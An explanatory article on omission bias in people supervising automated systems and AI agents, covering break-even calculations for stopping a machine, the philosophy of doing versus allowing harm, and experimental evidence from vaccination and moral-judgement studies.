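# Omission bias in human decisions to intervene in automated systems

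## What is omission bias, and how could it affect someone supervising a machine?

Omission bias is the tendency to treat harm from one's own act as worse than equal or greater harm from one's failure to act. Psychologists have studied it since about 1990, at first with written stories about topics such as vaccines, investments and a tennis tournament. The supervisor of an automated system watches it and can stop, override or correct it. Supervisors face the same kind of choice as the people in these studies, because stopping the system is an act and letting it run is an omission.

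Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself, is reorganising a company's customer database. Its supervisor sees a run of unexpected delete commands in the log. The agent may be removing duplicates, which is part of the job, or it may be deleting live records. If she stops it, the database will certainly go offline halfway through the change, and customers will lose the service for the afternoon. If she lets it continue and it is deleting live records, the company will lose data it may never recover.

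Here, pressing stop is an act and leaving the agent alone is an omission. Both terms refer to the supervisor's conduct, not the machine's, so waiting is an omission even though the database changes with every second that she waits. The default course is whatever happens if she does nothing. In this case the agent carries on to the end, because somebody configured the software that way. It could instead pause every ten minutes and resume only when she clicked "continue". Letting the agent go on would then require an act, and the default course would be a halted agent, with the same records at stake.

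### What makes it a bias

People often have good reason to judge omissions more mildly than acts. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) lists several: people may fail to act out of ignorance, while harmful acts usually take more effort, which suggests a stronger intention, and tend to have worse motives. The paper therefore uses the term "omission bias" only when intention, knowledge and outcome are the same and the difference in effort is trivial. The database case nearly meets these conditions. Whichever way she decides, the supervisor wants to protect the company and has the same log to consult, and a click takes almost no effort. But the harms differ, since the outage is certain and limited while the loss of records is uncertain and possibly much larger.

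Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, call the tendency a bias because they hold that it keeps people from achieving their own goals, even when they are aware of it. Some philosophers disagree and maintain that certain harmful acts really are worse than the matching omissions. Spranca and colleagues reply that these arguments ultimately rest on intuitions about particular cases, which often differ in more than whether the harm comes from an act or an omission. For example, if a dictator threatens to shoot ten prisoners unless a person shoots one, the person may be right to refuse, because giving in to such an ultimatum sets a precedent.

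The supervisor can decide what to do about the database without settling that dispute. Her aim is to limit the company's losses, and a lost afternoon costs the company the same whether she or the agent caused it. The dispute does matter when the machine is a car or a drone and people could be killed.

Baron and Ritov distinguish three patterns in which the bias can appear, and the database can illustrate each of them:

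- An observer condemns a supervisor who deliberately deleted a thousand records more than one who watched the agent delete the same thousand and deliberately let it happen.
- A supervisor prefers to risk a larger loss by waiting than to accept a smaller one by stopping.
- Stopping and waiting are equally attractive overall, one being better for the records and the other for the service, and the supervisor leans towards waiting because it requires no action.

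The company is worse off for the bias only where she accepts the larger loss.

How an observer judges the supervisor and what the supervisor chooses are separate matters, though psychologists have often called both "omission bias". *The omission strategy*, a paper on why people choose omissions, separates the two and proposes that people may choose an omission because others will condemn an omission less than an action. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in a review of the field called *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, also separate them, using "omission bias" for the preference and "action principle of harm" for the judgement. But usage has not settled. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), defines omission bias as a moral evaluation of harm and describes the findings on it as inconsistent.

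### The four results of a supervision decision

The supervisor either stops the agent or lets it run, and the agent is either making an error or doing the right thing. That gives four possible results.

| | The agent is making an error | The agent is doing the right thing |
|---|---|---|
| **The supervisor stops it** | Right stop: an outage, but the remaining records survive | Needless intervention: an outage for no benefit |
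| **The supervisor lets it run** | Missed intervention: the company loses records | Right non-intervention: the job finishes normally |

Stopping the system does visible damage even when it is the right decision. Customers lose the service, and the supervisor is the person who took it away. The records she saved are much harder to point to, because nobody sees the loss she prevented.

Omission bias makes a supervisor more likely to let the agent run (the bottom row of the table). Whether that is a mistake depends on how likely a machine error is and how bad each outcome would be. Above the break-even probability of error, stopping the agent has the lower expected loss. A supervisor shows omission bias if she thinks the probability of error is above that point but still lets the agent run because she does not want to cause the outage. Failing to stop an agent that turns out to be wrong does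 not by itself show omission bias, because she had to decide before she knew whether it was wrong.

### Other reasons for letting the machine run

Status quo bias is the bias most closely related to omission bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, described it as a pull towards "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, pointed out that this phrase contains two claims, that people like the present state of affairs and that they are reluctant to act. These tendencies usually favour the same choice, because things stay as they are unless somebody acts. Ritov and Baron wrote stories in which they lead to different choices. In one, an investment manager asks a client whether he would object to having his shares switched into another company. The switch goes ahead unless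 the client objects, so he must act to keep what he has.

The database case has the same structure. Attachment to the records as they stand gives a supervisor a reason to press stop, while reluctance to act gives her a reason to wait. But if she regards the running service, rather than the records, as the present state, attachment to it also favours leaving the agent alone, and the two motives are again hard to separate. Feldman and colleagues distinguish a further tendency, default bias, which is a pull towards whichever option is preset. In their example, a person who is not an organ donor accepts enrolment when it is the default, and so departs from the status quo.

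The reversed-default test can isolate a preference for inaction by posing the same choice twice, once with each outcome as the default. In the first version, the agent runs unless the supervisor stops it. In the second, it halts unless she extends its permission. Halting causes the same outage in both. If she lets it run in the first version and lets it halt in the second, she favours inaction itself. If she keeps it running in both, she wants it to run, perhaps because she trusts it or fears the outage. Inattention would also produce inaction in both versions, so the test works only if the supervisor is following events.

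Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quote an established definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak and a strong form. Suppose the agent's status panel reads "no errors", but the log plainly shows delete commands. A supervisor with weak automation bias accepts the panel's report and never opens the log. A supervisor with the strong form reads the log but still trusts the panel over what she saw there. They count a mistake as automation bias only if evidence against the machine's cue was accessible, and they exclude mistakes caused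 by an unreasonable workload.

In both forms of automation bias, the supervisor goes along with the panel. A supervisor with omission bias may doubt the panel and still not intervene. She may think the agent is probably destroying records, but wait because she would feel responsible for an outage if she stopped it, and would see the lost records as the agent's doing. Better evidence of the fault might cure automation bias if the supervisor gave it proper weight. It would do less for someone who already suspects the fault but is reluctant to press the button.

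A supervisor may also simply fail to notice a problem, perhaps because they are answering a customer's email while the delete commands scroll past. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies on human operators, reports that complacency occurs in this kind of situation, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Jovchevski and colleagues think that weak automation bias resembles complacency, and the two are indeed hard to distinguish. Neither has much to do with omission bias, since a person who has not noticed a problem has not compared the harm of acting with the harm of waiting.

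Finally, she may have judged, with good reason, that the agent is probably right. Perhaps it has issued the same commands correctly in hundreds of earlier runs, and last night's backup is intact. Letting it run is then the better decision, even if this run goes wrong, and a bad result would not be evidence of omission bias.

All of these look the same from outside, because in each case nobody stopped the agent. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know whether the supervisor saw the delete commands, what she thought they meant, how likely she thought an error was, and how she weighed an outage against lost records.

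### Two meanings of "omission"

Automation research uses the word "omission" in a different sense that is easy to confuse with the one above. In that field, an omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot who relies on the autopilot and fails to correct a drift in altitude because the system gives no alert, although the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan. The pilot does nothing because he has not noticed the drift, not because he has decided that a wrong correction would be worse than a wrong altitude.

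Omission error and omission bias can therefore occur separately. Suppose a separate monitoring program raises an alarm over the delete commands. The supervisor believes the alarm but lets the agent run because she cannot bring herself to cut off the service. This is not an omission error in the automation sense, since the machine prompted her to act, but it may well be omission bias. If no alarm sounds and she never looks at the log, her failure to act is an omission error but probably not omission bias.

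The word "commission" also has two meanings. In the psychology of omission bias, a commission is any act, good or bad, while in automation research a commission error means wrongly following a machine's cue. A supervisor who needlessly stops an agent that is working properly because of a false alarm has made a commission error in the second sense.

When researchers count omission errors in a flight simulator, they measure how often pilots missed unannounced problems, not how pilots weigh harm from acting against harm from waiting. "Missed intervention" is the safer term for a failure to act, whether the person overlooked the problem or preferred to wait, because it describes the result without implying a cause.

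### Action bias

Supervisors can also make the opposite error and intervene when they should not. In *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, Patt and Zeckhauser (2000) observe that people like to act, often for good reasons, and define action bias as carrying this preference into situations where those reasons do not apply. A supervisor with this bias stops the agent because acting feels better than doing nothing. If the agent was only clearing duplicates, the customers lose their afternoon and nothing is gained by stopping it.

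Whether a person favours acting or doing nothing may depend on what is normal in the setting. *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) builds on norm theory, which holds that a bad outcome feels worse when it follows unusual behaviour. Inaction is often the norm, so people regret a bad outcome more when they acted. But goalkeepers normally jump to one side during a penalty kick, so one who stands still in the centre and concedes has departed from the norm by doing nothing. Bar-Eli and colleagues therefore expect the bias to reverse where acting is the norm. Feldman and colleagues argue more generally that the demands of a role, or a loss shortly before the decision, can make action the expected response.

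Both settings could arise with the database. On a routine overnight job that has run a hundred times, leaving the agent alone is normal, and a supervisor who stops it has to explain why. But if another agent wiped a table a week ago and managers are asking why nobody intervened, the supervisor may instead have to justify waiting.

Needless interventions can also come from too little trust in the machine. Researchers call it disuse when people rely on automation less than its performance warrants, and algorithm aversion when they discount or override an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it does better than human judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues observe that people can trust a machine too much or too little. A supervisor with algorithm aversion underestimates the agent, whereas one with action bias may rate it correctly and still press stop.

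## When is leaving the machine alone a mistake?

Leaving a machine alone is a mistake when, on the evidence the supervisor has, the expected loss from doing so is greater than the expected loss from stopping it. This depends on the probability p that the machine is making an error, the loss L if nobody stops the error, and the loss S from a needless intervention.

- Letting the machine run costs L if it is in error and nothing if it is not, so the expected cost is pL.
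- Stopping it costs S if it was doing the right thing and nothing if it was in error, so the expected cost is (1 − p)S.

Stopping is therefore cheaper when pL > (1 − p)S. Adding pS to both sides gives p(S + L) > S, so the supervisor should intervene when

p > S / (S + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which depends only on the ratio between the two costs. If an unstopped error costs nine times as much as a needless stop, the break-even probability is 10%, whether the losses are in the hundreds or the millions.

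The formula leaves out the harm from a justified stop. In the database example, customers lose the service even when the supervisor is right to stop the agent. If every stop causes harm S, she should intervene when pL > S, or p > S/L. If L is nine times S, the threshold is about 11% instead of 10%, so the simplification matters little when L is much larger than S.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that the company would lose $90,000 if the agent deleted live records and $10,000 if the supervisor stopped it needlessly. The break-even probability is 10,000 / (10,000 + 90,000), or 10%.

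Now suppose she gives triple weight to harm caused by her own actions. In veto mode, the agent runs unless she stops it, so a needless stop feels like a loss of 30,000. Her threshold for stopping rises to 30,000 / (30,000 + 90,000), or 25%. In approval mode, the agent runs only if she approves, so approving a run that destroys records feels like a loss of 270,000. She now refuses whenever the probability of error is above 10,000 / (10,000 + 270,000), or about 3.6%.

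At an error probability of 20%, letting the agent run has an expected cost of 18,000, and stopping it costs 8,000. But in veto mode, the biased supervisor counts the 8,000 as 24,000, so she lets the agent run. Her bias costs the company 10,000 on average each time she faces this choice. The table shows what she does at other probabilities.

| Probability of error | Expected cost of letting it run | Expected cost of stopping or refusing | Cheaper choice | Biased choice in veto mode | Biased choice in approval mode |
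|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,800 | 9,800 | Let it run | Lets it run | Approves |
| 5% | 4,500 | 9,500 | Let it run | Lets it run | Refuses |
| 20% | 18,000 | 8,000 | Stop | Lets it run | Refuses |
| 40% | 36,000 | 6,000 | Stop | Stops | Refuses |

The same bias therefore leads to different mistakes in the two modes. In veto mode, she fails to intervene when she should if the probability of error is between 10% and 25%. In approval mode, she blocks runs she should approve if the probability is between 3.6% and 10%. These ranges are calculated for a supervisor assumed to have the bias, and experiments are needed to test whether real supervisors behave this way. It is also uncertain whether seeing the calculation would change her mind.

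### Testing for a preference for inaction

Investigators seldom know p, L and S. The reversed-default test does not require them, because their values stay the same when the default changes.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, OMIT, that poses each dilemma twice, changing what happens if the decision-maker does nothing. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to euthanise it. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. If the driver answers "no" to both, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies quickly in the second. OMIT counts this pair of answers as omission bias, because the choices have only the driver's inaction in common.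 "Yes" to both counts as action bias. One "yes" and one "no", in either order, shows a consistent preference about whether to euthanise the deer.

OMIT tests language models rather than people. Lee and colleagues gave eight models 218 pairs of dilemmas, and the share of pairs on which a model chose inaction twice ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. The model with the lowest omission bias also had the highest action bias, at 22.7%, so a low score on one bias does not mean that the default has no effect on a model's choices. The dilemmas were unusually hard. The researchers had a language model answer each one in the role of five moral philosophers, and kept it only if at least two of the philosophers consistently wanted opposite outcomes. Omission bias averaged about 30% across the eight models on these dilemmas, compared with about 17% on a random sample from the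 full pool.

These rates may also reflect a tendency to answer "no" rather than omission bias, because "no" always means inaction in OMIT. The method comes from *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, which compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models in that research had a systematic yes–no bias that people did not show. A test of human supervisors could avoid the problem by asking half of them "Will you let it continue?" and the other half "Will you stop it?"

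Telling someone to imagine the other default may not help. When Lee and colleagues told the models to do this before giving a final answer, the average rate of double inaction rose from 30% to 57%. Asking them to think step by step lowered it to 14% but raised double action from about 6% to 14%. People may not respond to these instructions as the models did.

For a supervisor, the two versions of the test correspond to veto mode and approval mode. With the costs in the worked example, the test can reveal a supervisor's bias only at probabilities between 3.6% and 25%. At 20%, the biased supervisor lets the agent run in veto mode but refuses to start it in approval mode, which reveals her bias. At 40%, she stops it in veto mode and refuses to start it in approval mode, as an unbiased person would.

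A default can also be evidence of how reliable a system is. A supervisor might reasonably think that engineers let one agent run unless stopped because they had found it reliable, and required approval for another because they had not. She would then have good reason to decide differently in each mode. To rule this out, an experimenter has to tell participants that the default was chosen at random, or give them the probability of error.

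### Could it be right to treat acts and omissions differently?

Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Woollard's paper on driverless cars, *The New Trolley Problem*, illustrates this view with two cases. Bob has a snakebite and will die unless he reaches hospital in time. In the first case, a boulder blocks the road, and the only way to clear it in time is to push it down a slope, where it will kill Victor. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could save him by blocking it with his car, but would then reach the hospital too late. Woollard holds that Bob may not push the boulder in the first case but may drive on in the second.

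In 1975, James Rachels made the best-known attack on the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the debate that followed. Rachels imagined Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction means a stronger reason is needed to override someone's right not to be harmed than to override their right to be helped. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so they can be equally bad even if the distinction is sound.

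Even if Quinn and Woollard are right, their arguments do little to justify a supervisor who lets the agent destroy records. Woollard argues that our bodies and belongings are truly ours only if others may not harm them and we are sometimes free to refuse to use them for other people's benefit. But this supervisor has already agreed to step in, so pressing the button takes nothing from her that she has not offered. Since the company bears the loss whether or not she intervenes, allowing the larger loss protects nobody's rights.

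A supervisor who does nothing may also be doing harm, not merely allowing it. Philippa Foot pointed out that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled. A supervisor whose job is to press stop may be in a similar position when she fails to press it. In a closer example from Quinn, a train passenger sees someone tied to the track and could stop the train, but lets it go on because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person, since the train is running on his behalf. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who lets a doubtful run continue because she wants the job finished may be responsible for doing the damage. Other philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing it in other ways. Woollard argues that for driverless cars the distinction depends partly on what people expect of those who make and own them, and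 on the conditions for putting the cars on the road, though some of these conventions do not yet exist.

People seem to consider a person's role when they make moral judgements. In three experiments reported in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) asked people to judge harmful acts and matching omissions, such as lying and deliberately withholding the truth. People judged the acts to be worse, but the gap was smaller when the person being judged had a role with more responsibility. This suggests that observers would excuse a supervisor's inaction less readily than a passer-by's, although the stories concerned relationships such as friend and stranger, or superior and equal. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) say that researchers had not yet systematically tested how social context affects moral judgement.

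The philosophical case for leaving the machine alone is much stronger when an intervention would injure someone who was otherwise safe. A remote supervisor might be able to steer a car away from five pedestrians and into five others. The formula treats the two choices as equal, since five people are hurt either way. Frances Kamm discusses the same choice with a runaway trolley and holds that a bystander must not turn it. A supervisor's job does not obviously give her the right to redirect the car either. She is therefore not necessarily biased if she redirects danger towards other people only when this would clearly save lives on balance, and the break-even probability is the wrong standard for judging her.

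### Practical reasons for holding back

Stopping a machine can have unforeseen side effects. Halting the agent halfway through a change might corrupt the database, for example, and a supervisor who knows this has good reason to hesitate. She should include that risk in the expected cost of stopping. If any stop carries a 10% chance of corruption costing 50,000, the expected cost goes up by 5,000 and the break-even probability rises from 10% to 15%, so she should still stop the agent at 20%.

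Uncertainty about the effects of stopping a machine is a poor reason to leave it running if the operator ignores the unknown effects of waiting. An agent that is issuing unexpected commands may also have side effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general form of this problem, an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so a strict rule against doing harm would require us to be as passive as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when the behaviour raises somebody's risk of harm, judged beforehand. On her view, evidence that stopping the machine makes a particular harm more likely would count against stopping it, but the bare possibility that something might go wrong would not.

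Limits of authority are a better excuse. If company rules let her pause the agent but only a manager can cancel the run, her failure to cancel it is not omission bias. She should pause it or call the manager, and the same arithmetic applies to that decision. A rule may also tell her to leave the agent alone unless she is at least 30% sure of an error. With the costs above, following the rule when she is 20% sure loses the company money, but whoever set the rule is at fault. Lee and colleagues kept the driver's superiors out of the friend's role for a related reason, because a "no" might then reflect obedience. A supervisor who has both the authority and the duty to stop the machine cannot use this excuse.

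The machine may also have a better record than the person watching it, but she has to combine that record with what she sees. Suppose 2% of the agent's runs go wrong, and unexpected delete commands appear in 60% of the faulty runs and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 runs, 200 are faulty and 120 of those show the commands, while 9,800 are sound and 490 of those show them. So 120 of the 610 runs with these commands are faulty, or about 20%, which is high enough that she should stop the agent when she sees them, even though 98% of its runs are sound.

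The answer changes if the warning sign is less reliable. If delete commands appeared in 20% of sound runs, only about 6% of the runs that showed them would be faulty, and she should let the agent continue. Her decision should depend on how well the sign separates faulty runs from sound ones, not on whether she could have done the agent's job better herself.

### Who decides that the machine needed stopping?

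These calculations assume there is a fact about whether the machine was in error. There usually is in the case of a deleted table, but when an AI agent spends an hour trying to fix a piece of software, it can be hard to say at which step, if any, a person should have interrupted.

Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three trained annotators to mark the steps in one run at which a Claude agent should be interrupted. The agent took 56 actions to repair a fault in an astronomy program and succeeded after struggling for a long stretch in the middle. The annotators worked independently from the same written instructions, which told them that interruptions should be the exception. For each action, they could mark that the agent should pause, reflect on alternatives or clarify what it did not understand.

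The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions. No action had a flag from all three, six had flags from two, and 17 had a flag from only one. Modgil measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For whether an action needed any interruption, alpha was 0.047, far below the 0.667 that researchers often treat as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The instructions were also hard to apply. One annotator's first attempt marked 53 actions for clarification, and Modgil discarded it, explained the task again and asked for another.

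These results come from one run and three annotators, so they cannot show how much supervisors disagree in general. The annotators also had no figures for how much harm an interruption or an unstopped error would do. Two of them could have agreed about what the agent was doing and still flagged different actions, because only one thought interruptions did little harm. A later correction to the paper concerns its automatic triggers and does not change the agreement figures.

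Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who scores supervisors against a single expert's opinion. Suppose a supervisor had interrupted the agent at exactly the eight points the first annotator chose. She would get a perfect score against that annotator's judgments, but against the third annotator's she would have missed 12 of 15 necessary interventions and made five needless ones. Her record would depend mostly on which annotator scored her, and an apparent reluctance to act could be just a difference of opinion.

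Modgil recommends collecting judgements from many annotators and treating the share who would intervene as the target. An action that 90% of them would have stopped is then a much clearer missed intervention than one on which they split evenly. An experimenter studying omission bias can more simply plant a known fault, state the penalty for each mistake and tell the supervisor how likely an error is. The experimenter can then calculate the break-even probability from the experiment's design, without annotators.

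## How strong is omission bias in experiments?

In experiments, people on average judge harm from an act moderately more harshly than the same harm from an omission. The difference is smaller when people decide what to do themselves, and its size depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Most of the evidence comes from written stories and some from games played for money, but none of the experiments in this section involved a machine.

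### The vaccination experiments

In the first experiment of *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990), 53 undergraduates imagined a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill some children, who are not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students stated the highest death rate from side effects that the government should tolerate if vaccination were compulsory. A table showed them the net reduction in deaths for each rate from 0 to 9 per 10,000. Any rate below 10 saves lives overall, so a person who cared only about the number of deaths would answer 9.

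| Highest death rate from the vaccine accepted (per 10,000) | Share of the 53 students |
|---|---|
| 0 (no risk at all) | 23% |
| 1 to 8 | 57% |
| 9 or 10 | 9% |
| No usable answer | 11% |

Eighty percent of the students would have turned down some vaccines that save lives on balance. A student who answered 5, for example, would reject a vaccine that kills 6 children in 10,000 and leave the disease to kill 10. Raising the cost from $2 to $10 per child made almost no difference, so price does not explain the refusals. A few students may have had another reason, since some said the government had no right to compel vaccination.

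The students also answered a version in which the vaccine could kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. The number of deaths at each rate stayed the same, but the share of students who accepted the maximum rate rose from 9% to 47%. Many had therefore objected to killing children who would otherwise have lived. Philosophers such as Woollard and Kamm defend a similar objection, so the first experiment does not by itself show that the students were mistaken.

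That defence is weaker when both risks fall on the same child. In a second experiment, Ritov and Baron asked 28 students to imagine deciding for their own one-year-old, who had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu without the vaccine. Four misunderstood the task. The other 24 accepted an average risk of about 5.5 in 10,000 from the vaccine, roughly half the risk from the disease. They gave much the same answers about a law requiring vaccination for everyone.

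In another version, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so vaccinated children could still die of flu. On average, the students now accepted a death rate of 7.1 in 10,000 among vaccinated children. A parent has the same reason to vaccinate in both versions, because the child's chance of dying is what matters, but in this version the flu causes the deaths rather than the vaccination.

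Missing information about the vaccine made the students even more cautious. When they learned that only 100 children in 10,000 were susceptible to its side effects, and that no test could identify these children, the average risk they accepted fell to about 4.4. It fell to 3.2 when they learned that the susceptible children had a high level of a certain chemical in their bodies. The overall risk had not changed in either case. Telling the students about a group susceptible to the flu had no significant effect. The experiments did not test decisions about automated systems, but a supervisor might be cautious in the same one-sided way if she heard that stopping the agent corrupts certain kinds of database and could not check whether hers was one of them.

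Another experiment reversed the question. Forty students read how many children the vaccine would kill and wrote down how many the flu would have to kill before they would vaccinate their child. When the vaccine killed 1,000 in 100,000, the average answer was 10,693, or about 11 times as many. When it killed 10 in 100,000, the average answer was 2,584, or about 258 times as many. Ritov and Baron call this "an immense omission bias". But the students could write any number, so a few very large answers could have raised these averages a lot.

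### Moral judgements of acts and omissions

The vaccination studies concern what people would do, but Spranca and colleagues mostly studied how people judge someone else. In their best-known story, John West, the best player at his tennis club, has reached the final of a tournament against Ivan Lendl, a famous professional. The winner will receive $20,000 and the loser $10,000. The two men have dinner at the club the night before, and John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. If Ivan eats the dressing, he will probably be awake half the night with a stomach ache, and John will have a chance of winning.

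The story has several endings. In one, John recommends the house dressing before Ivan has chosen, and Ivan orders it. In another, Ivan asks for Italian dressing and John persuades him to have the house dressing instead. In the omission ending, Ivan orders the house dressing himself and John says nothing, although he knows that a warning would stop Ivan. In all three endings, Ivan falls ill and John wins.

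Spranca and colleagues asked 57 students to rate how immoral John was in each ending on a 100-point scale. Thirty-seven students (65%) rated his silence as less bad than either recommendation, and only one did the reverse. A second story, about a witness who protects a neighbour either by lying to the police or by keeping quiet, gave almost the same result, with 39 students (68%) judging the silence less harshly. Among students who made a distinction, the gap averaged about 28 points and ranged from 1 to 70.

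John may seem less determined to harm Ivan when he only keeps quiet. To control for this, Spranca and colleagues gave another 36 students a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it unprompted. Of the 33 students who said that John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 (30%) still thought it worse to recommend the dressing than to stay silent, about half the share in the first experiment. Beliefs about intention may account for part of the drop, but the new version also left out what happened to Ivan and worded the question differently.

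The same 36 students also ranked the behaviour of Sam, a mechanic who sees a train rolling towards a group of workmen and can switch it onto a track where other men are working. Among the 32 usable answers, 21 students thought it worse to switch the train towards three men than to leave it heading for three others. Four students went further and ranked switching it from three men to two as no better than leaving it alone. Many people therefore blame a harmful act more than an equally harmful omission, but few of these students thought that avoiding an act justified putting an extra man at risk.

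### A replication with 313 people

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness experiment with 313 Americans recruited online. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. They made one deliberate change to the design, showing each participant only one ending of each story. In the original experiment, each student saw all the endings side by side, and critics suspected that the effect depended on this comparison.

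The effect still appeared. When John won the match, people who read that he had recommended the dressing rated his immorality at 78 out of 100 on average, compared with 64 among those who read that he had kept quiet. Researchers usually compare results across studies using Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. Across all the endings, d was 0.45 for the tennis story (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.69) and 0.47 for the witness story (0.24 to 0.69).

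A d of 0.45 is a moderate difference, with a lot of overlap between the groups. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who judged the act will have given a harsher rating than a randomly chosen person who judged the omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Jamison and colleagues converted the original results to the same scale and obtained much larger values, 1.21 and 1.46. These are not directly comparable with the new ones because the original figures come from differences within each student's ratings, which tend to vary less than the ratings of different people.

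The change of design also makes the new result harder to interpret as a bias. Participants thought the person who kept quiet intended the harm less than the person who acted (d = 0.28 in the tennis story and 0.58 in the witness story). Some may have judged the omission more mildly because they saw less intent to harm, which would not count as omission bias.

### What the pooled studies show

Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles in the meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*. The overall effect was g = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a small correction for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences, so it can be read the same way.

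The interval is consistent with anything from a slight average effect to a fairly large one. At the lower end, 0.14, a randomly chosen person who judged the act would be harsher than one who judged the omission only about 54% of the time. At the upper end, 0.77, the figure would be about 71%. Single studies can fall outside the interval.

The average of 0.45 also combines judgements with decisions. Yeung, Yay and Feldman found stronger effects for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, so the average is probably too high for a supervisor deciding whether to press stop, and more suitable for people judging her afterwards.

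They also looked for moderators, which are features of a study that go with a larger or smaller effect. There were signs that four of them mattered:

- whether the person in the story had a role that made them responsible
- whether participants considered themselves or somebody else
- what kind of outcome was at stake
- how the researchers designed the study.

These signs appeared only after the researchers had compensated for the small number of studies, and different statistical models gave different results. The first sign would matter most for supervisors, whose role is to step in. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work of their own in which people in a position of responsibility preferred action to inaction. But when Spranca and colleagues asked 48 students to make the same medical choice in the roles of physician, patient and public-health official, the preference for inaction did not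 differ significantly between the roles. It is therefore unclear whether responsibility weakens the bias, reverses it or has no effect on it.

Publication bias is also a concern because journals tend to favor studies that find an effect, which can lead a meta-analysis of published work to overstate it. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results, with some indication that it had occurred. The effect remained after most statistical corrections, though its size may have changed.

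### Do the vaccination studies show an omission bias?

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that the vaccination studies had not shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, and that such a reluctance would not clearly be a bias. In their own study of 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults, a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate when the risks from the vaccine and the disease were balanced. Two further experiments found problems with the earlier measures that could have made most people appear to oppose vaccination.

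Connolly and Reb found that people's intentions to vaccinate depended less on a preference for acting or not acting than on how much they expected to regret a bad result. Some chose vaccination to avoid regret, and others refused it for the same reason. Few participants mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices. Connolly and Reb concluded that there was no convincing evidence that a general omission bias plays an important role in vaccine decisions.

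Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data that they said showed omission bias with appropriate methods. They also found a small preference for whatever is normal, but it could not explain the omission bias. People differed a great deal, and some showed action bias. Baron and Ritov argued that omission bias matters even if only a substantial minority have it. For example, a vaccination programme can fail if a fifth of parents refuse.

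In their reply, Baron and Ritov also concluded that the effect depends largely on whether a person causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether the person acts at all. This partly concedes the complaint that the studies had not isolated omission. Stopping the database agent is both an act and a direct cause of the outage, so the two explanations lead to the same prediction for that supervisor.

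The two sides disagree less about how many people show the bias than it first appears. Ritov and Baron wrote in 1990 that most of their participants showed no bias. That is hard to reconcile with their first experiment, in which 80% set a limit below 9, but it is consistent with Connolly and Reb, who also found no bias in a majority of participants.

The scale in the vaccination studies probably explains part of the discrepancy. An unbiased student had to choose 9, close to the top, so anyone who misunderstood the question or picked a number near the middle would look biased against vaccination. The average for the student's own child was 5.5, close to the midpoint. Direct comparisons between two options show much less bias. Spranca and colleagues asked their 48 students to rate treating an infection and leaving it alone. Untreated, the infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage.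 The treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. Students rated doing nothing, the more harmful option, higher in only 19 of 144 comparisons (13%). A vaccine that carries three-quarters of the risk of the disease poses the same trade-off, and the average student in the vaccination study would have refused it.

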